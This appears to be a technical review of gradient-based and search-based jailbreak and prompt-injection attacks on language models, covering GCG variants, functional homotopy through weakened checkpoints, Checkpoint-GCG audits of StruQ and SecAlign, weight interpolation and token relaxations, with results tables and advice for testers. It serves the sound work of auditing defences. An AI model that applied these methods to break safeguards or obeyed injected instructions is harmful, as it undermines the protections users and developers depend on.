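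Zou and colleagues tested GCG on exact strings of 3 to 44 tokens, so the judge only had to compare text. GCG got Vicuna-7B to produce 88% of the strings and Llama-2 to produce 57%. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, reached 25% and 3% with the same batch size. The main difference is that AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance and uses the whole batch there, while GCG spreads the batch over all positions. Both models date from 2023, so the success rates are dated, but GCG's design is still in use.

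### A linear guess about a long jump

A language model represents each token internally as a vector, called its embedding. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at one position, the predicted effect of a swap is

g · (e_new − e_old),

where e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the old and new tokens. The prediction would be exact if the loss were a linear function of the embedding. Because the loss is curved, the prediction is reliable only for short moves, and replacing a whole token is often a long one.

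For example, suppose embeddings have two coordinates, the current token is at (0, 0), and the loss is 5 − 2x + x² + y². The gradient there is (−2, 0).

| New token | Embedding | Predicted change in loss | Real change in loss | Prediction plus 1.5 × distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| river | (1, 0) | −2.00 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| lantern | (1.5, 2) | −3.00 | +3.25 | +0.75 |
| maple | (0.5, 0) | −1.00 | −0.75 | −0.25 |

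The gradient ranks "lantern" first, although choosing it would raise the loss. "Lantern" lies 53 degrees off the downhill direction, but it ranks first because it is so far from the current token. *TAO-Attack* (2026) criticises GCG for mixing direction and step size in this way and proposes a selection rule that treats them separately.

In *Faster-GCG*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) instead add a penalty proportional to the distance between the two embeddings. This puts the three tokens in the example in the right order (last column). To test the penalty on a real model, they optimised a one-token suffix and compared the predicted and real rankings of the 64 shortlisted tokens. Agreement rose from 0.044 to 0.285, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means no agreement. The improved prediction is poor enough that the search still has to test many candidates.

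### Does the gradient earn its cost?

Wang and colleagues argue that token gradients are only marginally better than random choice. For 20 harmful requests, they tried every token in the vocabulary at four suffix positions per request, ranked the tokens by their actual loss, and compared this ranking with the gradient's. The overlap score was between 0.503 and 0.517 on four models, against about 0.50 for a random order. They contrast this with image models, where input changes are tiny and the same score usually exceeds 0.90.

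The score, called rank-biased overlap, takes the share of tokens that the two rankings' top-d lists have in common at every depth d, and averages these shares with weights meant to favour the top. Two random orders of N tokens share on average d/N of their top d. A score of 0.50 for random orders therefore means that the weighted average depth was half the vocabulary. For Llama-2 this is 16,000 tokens down the list, while GCG uses only the top 256.

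Such a score reveals little about the shortlist. Suppose a gradient ranked the 256 best tokens first, in exactly the right order, and everything else at random. If all depths count equally, which would give a random order the reported 0.50, this gradient would score only about 0.535 with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and about 0.511 with Llama-3's 128,256. The real gradient scored higher than that on Llama-3, where Wang and colleagues measured 0.517. The score therefore cannot show whether the shortlist is useful, since small improvements far down the ranking could also produce the same number.

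The agreement of 0.044 that Li and colleagues found concerns the order of tokens within the shortlist, which GCG ignores because it picks from the shortlist at random. GCG depends instead on whether the shortlist contains more good swaps than the rest of the vocabulary, and the agreement does not settle that.

The shortlist can help even if it contains few good swaps, because GCG keeps only the best of 512 candidates. Suppose one swap in 10,000 is very good. A random batch of 512 then has a 5% chance of containing one, by the same formula as for repeated sampling. If the gradient raises the share to one in 1,000, the chance is 40%, even though 99.9% of the shortlist is still useless.

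Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) found a pattern of this kind in *ADAPT*, where they used GCG to search for prompts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Among the candidates drawn from the gradient's shortlist, the highest-ranked swaps were barely more likely to help than the others. But they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement, because some of them were exceptionally good. The gradient also undervalued many helpful tokens, particularly punctuation and formatting. The pattern may differ when the goal is to get past a refusal rather than to activate a feature.

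The most direct evidence is Wang and colleagues' own comparison of GCG with greedy random search. Like GCG, greedy random search tries single-token swaps and keeps the best, but it draws the new tokens from the whole vocabulary. The comparison used the same 200 harmful requests for both searches, and a language model judged the responses.

| Model | Steps | GCG | Greedy random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
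| Llama-3 8B | 500 | 44.5% | 33.5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 1,000 | 59.0% | 47.0% |
| Llama-2 7B | 500 | 53.5% | 28.0% |
| Llama-2 7B | 1,000 | 63.5% | 37.5% |

At 1,000 steps, GCG led by 12 points on Llama-3 and 26 points on Llama-2. An appendix gives GCG's rate on Llama-2 as 69.5% instead of 63.5%, which would make the lead larger. On Mistral and Vicuna, both searches succeeded on at least 98.5% of requests within 500 steps, so those models are too easy to break to show which search is better.

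Wang and colleagues object that a step with a gradient takes 85% more time than one without. This means 1,000 random steps take as long as about 540 GCG steps, so comparing them with 500 GCG steps is roughly fair. On Llama-3, GCG reached 44.5% and random search 47.0%, a difference of five requests that could easily be due to chance. On Llama-2, GCG reached 53.5% and random search 37.5%, a gap of more than three standard errors. Given roughly equal time, the gradient made no clear difference on Llama-3 but helped a lot on Llama-2, which does not support the general conclusion that gradients barely help.

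The 85% figure may not apply to other set-ups. Zou and colleagues say that evaluating candidates takes up by far the largest part of the computation, and one backward pass should add little to a batch of 512. The overhead is larger when the batch is small or the software handles gradients inefficiently. Testers should time both kinds of step on their own hardware before choosing.

Another advantage of greedy random search is that it needs only the target loss, so someone who can see the model's output probabilities but not its weights can still run it. Wang and colleagues use it at each step of functional homotopy, which makes it the natural baseline for judging what the homotopy adds.

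### What later versions changed

Several 2024 versions of GCG changed how it chooses swaps. *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum* (2024) also uses gradient information from earlier steps. In *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2024) noticed that the winning swaps usually replaced tokens whose own gradient was positive. Their method, MAGIC, considers only those positions and changes several at once, for example four if 16 qualify. On 50 harmful requests to Llama-2, it succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 54% for GCG and 56% for the momentum version, and ran up to 1.5 times as fast.

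Faster-GCG, whose paper now covers models released up to February 2026, combines three changes. Besides the distance penalty, it favours the higher-ranked tokens in the shortlist and keeps a record of suffixes it has already tested. Ordinary GCG spent about 6% of its evaluations on suffixes it had seen before. On Llama-2 the results were:

| Search | Candidates tested | Final loss | Attack success rate | Time per run |
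| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | 32,000 | 0.350 | 58.2% | 7 minutes |
| GCG | 256,000 | 0.247 | 65.5% | 49 minutes |
| Faster-GCG | 32,000 | 0.268 | 66.0% | 7 minutes |
| Faster-GCG | 256,000 | 0.244 | 67.2% | 49 minutes |

Faster-GCG thus matched the full GCG run with an eighth of the evaluations, but with the larger budget it did only slightly better than GCG. Across five models, with 32,000 candidates each, its average success rate was 69.5%, compared with 65.8% for GCG. These rates are averages of graded scores from two judges, for the best of ten suffixes per request, so they are not comparable with those of Wang and colleagues.

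The three changes also depend on one another. Favouring higher-ranked tokens did almost nothing without the distance penalty, as expected when the ranking within the shortlist is nearly random. Without the record of tested suffixes, the other two changes lowered the success rate to 42.2%, below that of plain GCG. This is probably because a search that strongly favours certain swaps keeps returning to the same few.

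Another version uses a small model to screen the candidates. With batches of 512, this cut a run on Llama-2 from 49 minutes to 12, but the success rate fell from 65.5% to 56.8%.

Moving or lengthening the searched text can matter more than refining the token swaps. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) studies GCG with the searched tokens placed elsewhere in the prompt, such as the beginning. In *Faster-GCG*, putting the tokens before the request and doubling their number to 40 raised the average success rate from 69.5% to 78.1%. A continuation method that searches over 40 tokens should therefore be compared with a baseline that searches over 40 tokens in the same place.

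Whether the model reasoned before answering had a still larger effect. On Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from 2026, GCG succeeded 77.9% of the time when the model answered immediately and 30.5% when it reasoned first. Faster-GCG's success rate fell similarly, from 78.7% to 32.6%.

Testers without access to a model's weights can no longer rely on finding a suffix on an open model and using it on a closed one. In 2023, Zou and colleagues found that at least one of a handful of such suffixes worked for 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5. But GCG suffixes found on Qwen3.5-4B succeeded only 16.0% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4, 4.1% on Gemini 3 Flash and 0.0% on GPT-5 mini.

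### Luck and starting points

GCG makes random choices at every step, and its result can depend heavily on them. When Cardoso and colleagues ran it three times from the same prompt, the gap between the best and worst final activation was typically 20% of the strongest activation found in ordinary text. They attribute this to local minima. A single GCG run is therefore a weak baseline, and a continuation method that uses ten starting points should be compared with GCG using ten starting points. The tester can also use part of either budget to draw several responses from each suffix.

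In the same experiments, starting from a prompt that the model had written itself led to better results than starting from random tokens in 62% of cases. Zou and colleagues used a kind of warm start when they looked for one suffix that works on many requests. They began with a single request and added the next only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than optimising for all the requests at once. This is a simple continuation method, with the number of requests as the path parameter.

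A warm start can also hurt. I-GCG, another variant of GCG, starts from a suffix that already worked on a different request. In the Faster-GCG comparison, it reached 89.6% on Llama-2, compared with 58.2% for plain GCG, but it did worse than plain GCG on all four newer models. On Qwen3.5-4B, it reached 58.2%, compared with 77.9% for plain GCG. I-GCG also changes the target text, so the starting suffix may not be the only cause. The Llama-2 test used a starting suffix released by I-GCG's developers, while the tests on newer models used one successful suffix from the test set. There was no check that this suffix was close to a solution for the other requests.

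## Starting from a weaker model and stepping to the real one

A suffix that worked on one request may be far from a solution for another. Weakened copies of the tested model are a more promising source of starting suffixes, because a copy can differ from the model by as little as one training update. A suffix that works on such a copy may need only a small change to work on the model itself. The path parameter then describes the model's weights, and the path runs from a copy that misbehaves readily to the model that people will use.

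Wang and colleagues create the weakened copies by training the model to be less safe. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the less resistant versions that a developer already has from training the model to resist attacks.

### Weakening the model on purpose

A model's weights are real numbers, so gradient descent can change them in tiny steps, which is impossible with text. Functional homotopy takes advantage of this. Let F(p, x) be the target loss of a model with weights p on a prompt with suffix x. An ordinary search keeps p fixed and varies x. Functional homotopy varies both, one after the other:

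1. It keeps the suffix fixed, for example at 20 exclamation marks, and fine-tunes the weights until the loss is low. It saves the weights along the way.
2. It starts from the weakest copy, on which the exclamation marks already work.
3. It moves to a saved copy closer to the original model and runs a token search there, starting from the last successful suffix.
4. It repeats the third step until it reaches the original weights.

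Suppose a developer has trained a model never to print "hibiscus". A few hundred updates on examples containing the word would produce a copy that prints it with any suffix. A copy saved halfway through this tuning might need a suffix that makes the word somewhat more likely, and the original model might need one that makes it much more likely. The search starts on the fully tuned copy, moves to the halfway copy and then to the original, building up the suffix as the models become more resistant. Because the last search runs on the original weights, a suffix that succeeds there is a real failure input for the original model, even though the search began on a weaker one.

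Saving hundreds of full copies of a model would take terabytes. Wang and colleagues use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, their rank-16 correction has 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Each checkpoint takes 49 MB, compared with 13 GB for all of Llama-2, and 768 checkpoints take about 37 GB.

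The paper gives conflicting figures for the length of the chain. The main text gives 500 epochs of tuning, one part of the appendix gives 500 saved states, and another gives 64 epochs and 768 checkpoints. The loss plots refer to starting from "checkpoint 500", so the tuning probably produced 768 checkpoints and the search started from number 500.

### The binary search over checkpoints

Visiting 500 checkpoints for every request would be slow, partly because the software has to load new weights each time. Wang and colleagues therefore try to skip most of them. The original model is checkpoint 0 and the weakest copy is checkpoint 500. The search first tries checkpoint 250. If it finds a working suffix within a set number of steps, it takes that suffix to checkpoint 125, and so on. If it fails at 250, it discards the new suffix and tries checkpoint 375, which is closer to the last success.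 When no checkpoint is left between the failed one and the last success, it keeps the new suffix and continues searching on the same checkpoint.

Ordinary path following uses the same step-size rule, halving the step when the corrector fails. A run with no failures needs only nine searches, at checkpoints 250, 125, 62, 31, 15, 7, 3, 1 and 0. The jumps get shorter as the search approaches the original model. This suits the problem because Wang and colleagues found that the checkpoints closest to that model were the hardest to attack.

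However, when an attempt fails and the search falls back to a weaker checkpoint, the steps in that attempt do not count towards the total. The table shows the start of an imaginary run with a limit of 100 steps per attempt.

| Checkpoint | Starting suffix from | Steps used | Result | Steps counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 500 | 100 | failure | 0 |
| 375 | 500 | 20 | success | 20 |
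| 187 | 375 | 60 | success | 60 |
| 93 | 187 | 100 | failure | 0 |
| 140 | 187 | 30 | success | 30 |

The run has taken 310 steps, but only 110 of them count. A result for "1,000 steps" under this rule therefore took more work than 1,000 steps of an ordinary search, and Wang and colleagues do not report how much more.

### Results on four open models

The test used the same 200 harmful requests and four models as the comparison of GCG with greedy random search. Half of the requests came from AdvBench and half from HarmBench, two standard collections. A 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model trained as a judge classified each response as a failure or not. Only the two Llama models are useful for testing whether the path helps, because Mistral and Vicuna are too easy to break.

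Wang and colleagues added the path to three searches. Besides greedy random search and GCG, they used AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm that starts from hand-written jailbreak prompts and recombines them. The attack success rates after 1,000 steps were:

| Search | Llama-2, no path | Llama-2, with path | Llama-3, no path | Llama-3, with path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy random search | 37.5% | 99.5% | 47.0% | 76.5% |
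| GCG | 63.5% or 69.5% | 99.0% | 59.0% | 77.5% |
| AutoDAN | 61.5% | 68.5% | 19.5% | 14.5% |

With the path, random swaps do about as well as GCG's gradient-guided ones, with differences of 0.5 and 1.0 points, or one and two requests out of 200. Without the path, the gradient had given GCG a lead of at least 26 points on Llama-2, so a good starting suffix seems to make the gradient-based shortlist unnecessary. A tester who uses a path can therefore leave out the gradient to save time.

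The gain on Llama-3 appears late. After 500 steps, random search with the path had succeeded on 46.0% of requests and plain GCG on 44.5%, a difference of three requests. On Llama-2, the path was already far ahead by then, at 86.5% against 53.5%. Some steps attack weakened copies of the model, where a success does not yet count, so a run that stops early may never reach the real model.

AutoDAN's changes, up 7 points on one model and down 5 on the other, are both small enough to be chance with 200 requests. Wang and colleagues say its suffixes lack diversity because they all derive from one family of prompts. This would explain why a warm start does not help much, since the starting point does not matter if none of the strings a search can produce will work on the real model.

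### How much the flaws matter

The uncounted steps could explain some of these gains, but probably not all. Doubling the budget from 500 to 1,000 steps raised plain random search by 9.5 points on Llama-2 and 13.5 on Llama-3. If every further doubling added the same amount, random search would need about 90 times the budget to reach 99.5% on Llama-2, but only 4.5 times to reach 76.5% on Llama-3. On the same assumption, GCG would need about 12 times the budget to match its path version on Llama-2 and 2.4 times on Llama-3. This extrapolation is crude, and each doubling would probably add less near 100%. But failed attempts could easily have multiplied the work by two or three, as in the imaginary run above, and are unlikely to have multiplied it by 90. The Llama-2 result is therefore strong evidence that the path helps. Much of the Llama-3 gain might come from extra computation.

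The two baselines for GCG on Llama-2 matter less. Depending on which is right, the path added 35.5 points or 29.5.

Another problem is that Wang and colleagues tuned the weakened copies on the same 200 requests that they used for the test. The tuning never changes the model that the suffix finally has to break, so this overlap does less damage than in most machine-learning experiments, where it would invalidate the result because a model can memorise its test questions. However, the 99.5% success rate applies to requests that the tester chose before the tuning, and a path built for one set of requests might work less well for another.

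Tuning on the test requests also caused overfitting. The fine-tuning target was an opening sentence in which the model agrees to help, and a copy tuned too closely to it would produce only that sentence. The loss was then very low, but the judge rejected the response because it contained no help. Tuning on 8,000 examples from an existing red-teaming collection reduced this overfitting. A tester building such a path should check the weakest copy's responses with the judge before starting the search, since a low loss there does not guarantee that the easy problem has been solved.

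Fine-tuning took about 20 minutes, and a search of 1,000 steps on one request took about an hour. The tuning adds six seconds per request when shared among 200 requests, but would add a third to the search time for a single request. These figures exclude the failed attempts and the time needed to load checkpoints.

### Following a defence through its own training

Yang and colleagues avoid several of these difficulties by studying a different kind of failure, prompt injection. An attacker hides an instruction in material the model is supposed to process, such as an email it has to summarise. Yang and colleagues audited two defences that fine-tune a model to obey the user and ignore instructions in the data. StruQ separates the user's prompt from the data with special delimiters and trains the model on examples of correct behaviour. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of responses to prefer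 the one that answers the user over the one that obeys the injected instruction.

The auditors injected an instruction to print the word "Hacked" and searched for a suffix to append to it. The attack succeeded if the response began with that word. Success on this harmless target does not show that the model would follow a more dangerous instruction.

Yang and colleagues' method, Checkpoint-GCG, follows the training checkpoints in order, from the undefended model, on which GCG succeeded at least 98% of the time, to the fully defended one. At each checkpoint, GCG starts from the suffix it found at the previous one and stops as soon as greedy decoding produces the target word. If it has not succeeded after 1,000 steps, or if the loss has hardly changed for 250 steps, it takes its best suffix to the next checkpoint anyway. One GCG step took about three seconds on an A100 GPU.

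For comparison, Yang and colleagues ran plain GCG on the defended model for 500 steps, and then for as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG used across all its checkpoints. Each figure is the attack success rate on 50 prompts.

| Defence | Model | GCG, 500 steps | GCG, same total steps | Checkpoint-GCG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StruQ | Llama-3 8B | 26% | 50% | 100% |
| StruQ | Mistral 7B | 88% | 90% | 100% |
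| StruQ | Qwen2 1.5B | 48% | 52% | 90% |
| SecAlign | Llama-3 8B | 6% | 12% | 88% |
| SecAlign | Mistral 7B | 18% | 22% | 96% |
| SecAlign | Qwen2 1.5B | 32% | 32% | 84% |

Extra steps alone don't explain the gains on SecAlign, though they might explain those of functional homotopy. In the equal-steps column, extra steps added at most six points to plain GCG on SecAlign, while the same number of steps along the path added 52 to 82. Almost half of the successful runs on Llama-3 with SecAlign needed fewer than 1,000 steps in total.

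The rise described in the paper's abstract, from near zero to as much as 96%, combines two effects. SecAlign's developers had reported a GCG success rate of 1% on Mistral. Yang and colleagues got 18% with the same number of steps and traced the difference to the original test code, which computed the loss with one prompt template and tested the suffix with another. The path accounts for the rise from 22% to 96%. On Llama-3, where the developers had reported 0%, the corresponding rise is from 12% to 88%. The revised paper gives plain GCG's success rate against StruQ on Llama-3 as 26% in one place and 42% in another, though both are far below 100%.

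The gain was smaller when Yang and colleagues applied the method to ordinary jailbreaks. They fine-tuned Llama-3 to refuse harmful requests and allowed a suffix of only five tokens. According to a judge that looks for standard refusal phrases, the success rate rose from 56% with plain GCG to 68% with checkpoints. A stricter judge, which scores from 0 to 1 how fully a response answers the request, gave averages of 0.34 for plain GCG and 0.50 with checkpoints. Plain GCG ran for only 500 steps here, so some of the difference may come from the extra computation used with checkpoints.

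All the models in both papers date from 2023 or 2024, and none reasons before it answers. GCG does much worse on a newer model that reasons first, and a path through such a model's checkpoints might lose some of its advantage too.

### Why an old suffix stays useful

Yang and colleagues give a short argument for why neighbouring checkpoints should have similar solutions. Let f(s; θ) be the log-probability of the target word when the suffix is s and the weights are θ, so that f is the negative of the target loss. Let ℓ be the loss that the defence's training minimises and η the learning rate. One training update changes the weights by −η∇ℓ, and to a first approximation the log-probability changes by

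−η ∇f · ∇ℓ,

where both gradients are with respect to the weights. The defence is meant to make the target word less likely, so the two gradients should point in roughly similar directions, and the change should be negative. It should also be small, because η is small. One update therefore weakens the old suffix slightly instead of making it useless.

The argument assumes that the best suffix varies continuously with the weights. The best suffix can change abruptly, but a suffix that was nearly as effective as the best one will remain so after a small enough update.

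One run is consistent with this. The suffix that broke the undefended model was almost as likely to work on checkpoint 7, and a few GCG steps recovered the lost probability. At later checkpoints, the probability of success often fell after the suffix was moved to a new checkpoint, then recovered quickly. Yang and colleagues also ran GCG on each of these checkpoints starting from a suffix of exclamation marks, with the same number of steps at each. It made progress on the early checkpoints, but a few checkpoints later its probability of success stayed close to zero.

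In successful runs on Llama-3 with SecAlign, most of the search steps fell between checkpoints 10 and 50, out of almost 900. At earlier checkpoints the existing suffix usually worked immediately, and at later ones it needed only small changes. The model apparently acquired most of its resistance in a short period near the start of training.

### Choosing checkpoints

This uneven progress makes the choice of checkpoints important. Yang and colleagues compared several rules for choosing them on 20 prompts, again with Llama-3 and SecAlign. Their preferred rule keeps checkpoints where the gradient norm is above a threshold. The gradient norm measures how strongly training is changing the weights. All the rules include the undefended model and the final one.

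| Rule | Checkpoints | Success rate | Average total steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every checkpoint | 898 | 100% | 4,228 |
| Gradient norm above 0.05 | 102 | 100% | 3,077 |
| Gradient norm above 0.1 | 64 | 100% | 2,033 |
| Gradient norm above 0.3 | 29 | 90% | 1,475 |
| Gradient norm above 0.4 | 19 | 50% | 1,721 |
| Gradient norm above 0.5 | 12 | 45% | 1,213 |
| Gradient norm above 0.6 | 5 | 20% | 798 |
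| Every 10th checkpoint | 91 | 95% | 4,037 |
| Every 50th checkpoint | 19 | 65% | 4,676 |

Using 64 well-chosen checkpoints succeeded as often as using all 898 and took half the steps. Even spacing wastes effort because it leaves large gaps where the model changes fast and adds unnecessary checkpoints where it hardly changes.

The advantage of the gradient norm over other sensible rules is less clear. Keeping the checkpoints from the first 30 training steps and every hundredth one after that gave 40 checkpoints and a success rate of 85% with 1,553 steps. The closest gradient-norm run had 41 checkpoints and reached 90% with 1,764 steps. That five-point difference is one prompt out of 20. A developer who did not record gradient norms can therefore choose many checkpoints from the start of training and fewer from later on, if the early ones still exist.

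The thresholds do not carry over from one training run to another. To get about 100 checkpoints, Yang and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.05 for SecAlign on Llama-3 but 4.5 for StruQ on the same model. It makes more sense to decide how many checkpoints the budget allows and set the threshold to match.

The perfect scores in the table also need some caution. The run with 102 checkpoints succeeded on all 20 prompts, but the same settings succeeded on 88% of the larger set of 50. The two results are compatible, because 20 successes in a row only show that the true rate is probably above 85%, by the 3/n rule.

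### Other starting points and other searches

Checkpoint-GCG changes only the starting suffix for the final search. Yang and colleagues also tested four simpler starting suffixes on Llama-3 with SecAlign, running GCG directly on the defended model for 500 steps. Exclamation marks, random strings with restarts, and the target word repeated to fill the suffix each gave a success rate of 6%. A suffix that had already broken the same defended model on another prompt gave 16%, compared with 88% for Checkpoint-GCG.

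This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because Checkpoint-GCG could use thousands of steps. Exclamation marks reached 12% with the full budget, and the other three might also have improved with more steps, but it seems unlikely that any would have come close to 88%.

Yang and colleagues also tested changes to the GCG algorithm, this time with as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG. Keeping a buffer of earlier candidates gave 2%, a different loss function gave 10%, and swapping several tokens at once gave 16%. In this setting, the starting suffix mattered much more than improvements to the search.

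Stepping through checkpoints also helped BEAST, a beam search that uses no gradients. A beam search keeps several candidate strings at once and extends the most promising. BEAST normally builds a suffix one token at a time, so it can't start from a complete suffix found on an earlier checkpoint. Yang and colleagues changed it to keep the length fixed and resample one random position at each step. On 20 prompts, this version succeeded 80% of the time with checkpoints, while BEAST on the defended model alone never succeeded. The change to the algorithm may account for part of the gain, unless the direct attack used the same modified version. Together with Wang and colleagues' results for random swaps, this result suggests that the benefit does not depend on GCG.

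To find one suffix that works on many prompts, Yang and colleagues combined the checkpoint path with Zou and colleagues' method of adding prompts one at a time. At each checkpoint they built up to ten training prompts, then started the next checkpoint from the resulting suffix. On 198 new prompts, the final suffixes succeeded 75.3% of the time on Llama-3 with SecAlign, 89.9% on Mistral and 78.3% on Qwen2. Plain GCG with the same number of steps succeeded 0%, 3.0% and 3.5% of the time. On another set of 500 prompts with varied injected instructions, the Llama-3 suffix's success rate fell to 40.0%, while the Mistral suffix's was 88.6%.

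Longer suffixes generalised less well. On Llama-3, the search always found a suffix for all ten training prompts at each length, but success on new prompts fell from 75.3% with 20 tokens to 64.1% with 25 and 45.5% with 30. The extra tokens probably let the search fit details of the training prompts. A tester who wants a suffix that works widely should measure it on prompts the search never used.

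Developers can also use the suffixes to repair a model. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the SecAlign version of Llama-3 further on 30 prompts with Checkpoint-GCG suffixes attached, then attacked it with Checkpoint-GCG again on 20 other prompts. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 50%, compared with 85% after training with plain GCG suffixes and 95% after training with the injected instruction alone. The repaired model still failed half the time, even though it had seen the same injected instruction in training.

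### Attackers without checkpoints

A suffix found using a developer's checkpoints works on the final model, and anyone who typed it in would get the same result. An auditor who wants to know whether a failure input exists can therefore count it, even though real attackers do not have the checkpoints. Their lack of access matters more if the auditor wants to know how likely an attacker is to find the suffix.

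Yang and colleagues tested two ways in which attackers could manage without checkpoints. If the weights of the undefended and defended models are both public, an attacker can construct the models in between by interpolation:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ₀ + λθ₁,

where θ₀ are the undefended weights and θ₁ the defended ones. A weight that is 0.20 before the defence and 0.28 after it would be 0.22 at λ = 0.25. Such mixtures follow a straight line between the two models, whereas training usually takes a winding route, so the developer may never have had a model with these exact weights. Yang and colleagues found that the interpolated models were nevertheless usable as stepping stones.

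Interpolation is also convenient for testers. If the defence is a low-rank correction BA, the intermediate models are W + λBA, and a single file replaces the whole set of checkpoints. The tester can place steps anywhere and add more where the old suffix stops working, rather than being limited to the checkpoints someone saved. Equal steps in λ need not produce equal changes in behaviour, so the tester still needs to control the step size. Interpolation could in principle also replace the saved checkpoints in functional homotopy, but a straight path might be harder to follow than the training path, so the tester would have to compare them.

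An attacker who cannot get the defended weights can build a suffix on a similar model and try it on the target. Yang and colleagues took suffixes that worked on many prompts for one defended model and applied them to a separately released model with SecAlign++, an improved version of the defence. Some of these attacks succeeded, but the suffixes did not transfer between model families. They note that, since they first released their results in May 2025, other researchers have broken the same defences with attacks that need no checkpoints. The low success rates in the original evaluations therefore reflected weak searches, and the checkpoint audit revealed this early, without anyone having to invent a better attack.

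### Does the path matter, or only the start?

The results so far could have two explanations. The intermediate models may guide the search to suffixes it could not otherwise reach. Or the weakest model may simply provide a good starting suffix, in which case a tester could take it straight to the real model. An experiment to distinguish these would start a search on the real model from the solution to the easiest problem and give that search as many steps as the full path uses. Neither paper reports this experiment.

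The closest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues' comparison of checkpoint rules. The success rate was 20% with five checkpoints (three between the undefended model and the final one), 90% with 29, and 100% with 64. The runs with fewer checkpoints also used fewer steps, which could explain part of the difference. However, using every 50th checkpoint took an average of 4,676 steps and reached 65%, while using 64 checkpoints chosen by gradient norm took 2,033 and reached 100%. Extra steps did not make up for poorly placed checkpoints, so the intermediate stages seem to matter on this model.

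The evidence for functional homotopy is thinner. For each model, Wang and colleagues took 25 requests on which GCG had failed but the path from checkpoint 500 had succeeded, and started the path from less weakened copies instead. It then succeeded on 13 requests for Llama-2 and six for Llama-3. Starting from a very weak copy therefore helps, but the experiment removed only the easy early stages, so it does not show whether the later ones are needed. The binary search could supply better evidence because it tries large jumps before smaller ones. A log of which jumps succeeded would show how many intermediate copies each request needed.

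Both papers show that suffixes found on intermediate models become steadily more relevant to the real model. Wang and colleagues found that the suffixes' average loss on the original model fell as the search moved along the path. Yang and colleagues measured attention, which is how a model weighs different parts of its input. When they gave the final model suffixes from successive checkpoints, its attention shifted from the user's instruction to the injected text, mostly between checkpoints 10 and 50. Neither measurement rules out that a direct search would make the same progress. The relation is weaker in the opposite direction, since suffixes that break the real Llama models often fail on their weakened copies.

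The missing experiment would give a direct jump the same budget as Yang and colleagues' search. With 64 checkpoints, that search averages about 2,000 steps per prompt, or 1.7 hours at three seconds a step, so running the experiment on 50 prompts would take only about 85 hours on one A100.

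## Softening the text or the target instead of the model

A tester who has only the final model can still build a path by making another part of the problem easier. The tester can replace each token of the suffix with an adjustable blend of tokens, change the blends smoothly by gradient descent, and then force each blend back to a single token. The tester can also keep real tokens throughout but start with an easier task, such as a shorter target or one prompt out of ten.

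### Blends of tokens and the rounding gap

An ordinary suffix has one token at each position, represented by a one-hot vector. A continuous relaxation allows a mix of tokens at each position, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1, such as 0.7 for "river" and 0.3 for "lantern". The model receives the weighted average of the two embeddings and processes it like any other vector, although no text would produce it.

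The relaxed problem includes every real suffix as a special case, so its lowest loss is at most that of the best real suffix and can be much lower. Suppose embeddings have a single coordinate x, "river" is at −1, "lantern" is at 1, and the loss is x². Either token alone has a loss of 1, but an equal blend has x = 0 and a loss of 0. Rounding the blend to either token brings the loss back to 1. This rounding gap comes from the curvature of the loss. If the loss were linear in the weights, no blend could beat the best single token.

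Akar measured the gap on the harmless task of making a model answer in German. He optimised 20 free vectors in place of a suffix, and these worked on 97% of 30 prompts for Gemma-2-2B and 93% for Qwen3-1.7B. When he replaced each vector with the nearest token, none of the resulting suffixes produced a German answer. A token search with the same objective succeeded on 53% and 80% of prompts, so working suffixes existed that rounding failed to find. Akar's vectors could lie anywhere in embedding space, including at points no blend of tokens can reach, so the gap may be smaller for blends.

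Tightening the blends gradually can help the search avoid bad ones. We can add a third token, "maple", to the example at 0.25, where its loss is 0.06. A blend of 80% "maple" and 20% "river" has a loss of 0 and rounds to "maple", which is nearly as good. At first, the equal blend of "river" and "lantern" has the same loss as this blend. If each blend must then put at least 80% of its weight on one token, the "maple" blend still qualifies, but the best permitted blend of "river" and "lantern" has a loss of 0.36. The loss therefore rises while the search can still move weight to another token, although the search may get stuck near "river" anyway.

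### Lowering a temperature

The Gumbel-softmax method gives each token a score s and turns the scores into weights with a temperature τ:

weight of token i = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

This temperature controls the blending and is separate from the one used for sampling responses. For three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are:

| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
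| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

With this formula alone, the search could cancel the cooling by shrinking its scores. Scores of 0.25, 0.125 and 0 at temperature 0.25 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0 at temperature 2. Gumbel-softmax prevents this by adding random noise of a fixed size to the scores at every step. At a low temperature, the differences between noisy scores are large compared with τ, so one token gets most of the weight in each draw.

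However, different draws can favour different tokens. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first token dominates 67% of the draws, the second 24% and the third 9%, no matter how low the temperature is. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* points out that lowering the temperature makes each draw nearly discrete but doesn't make the scores favour one token more strongly. The search may therefore spend much of its time on suffixes other than the one it returns.

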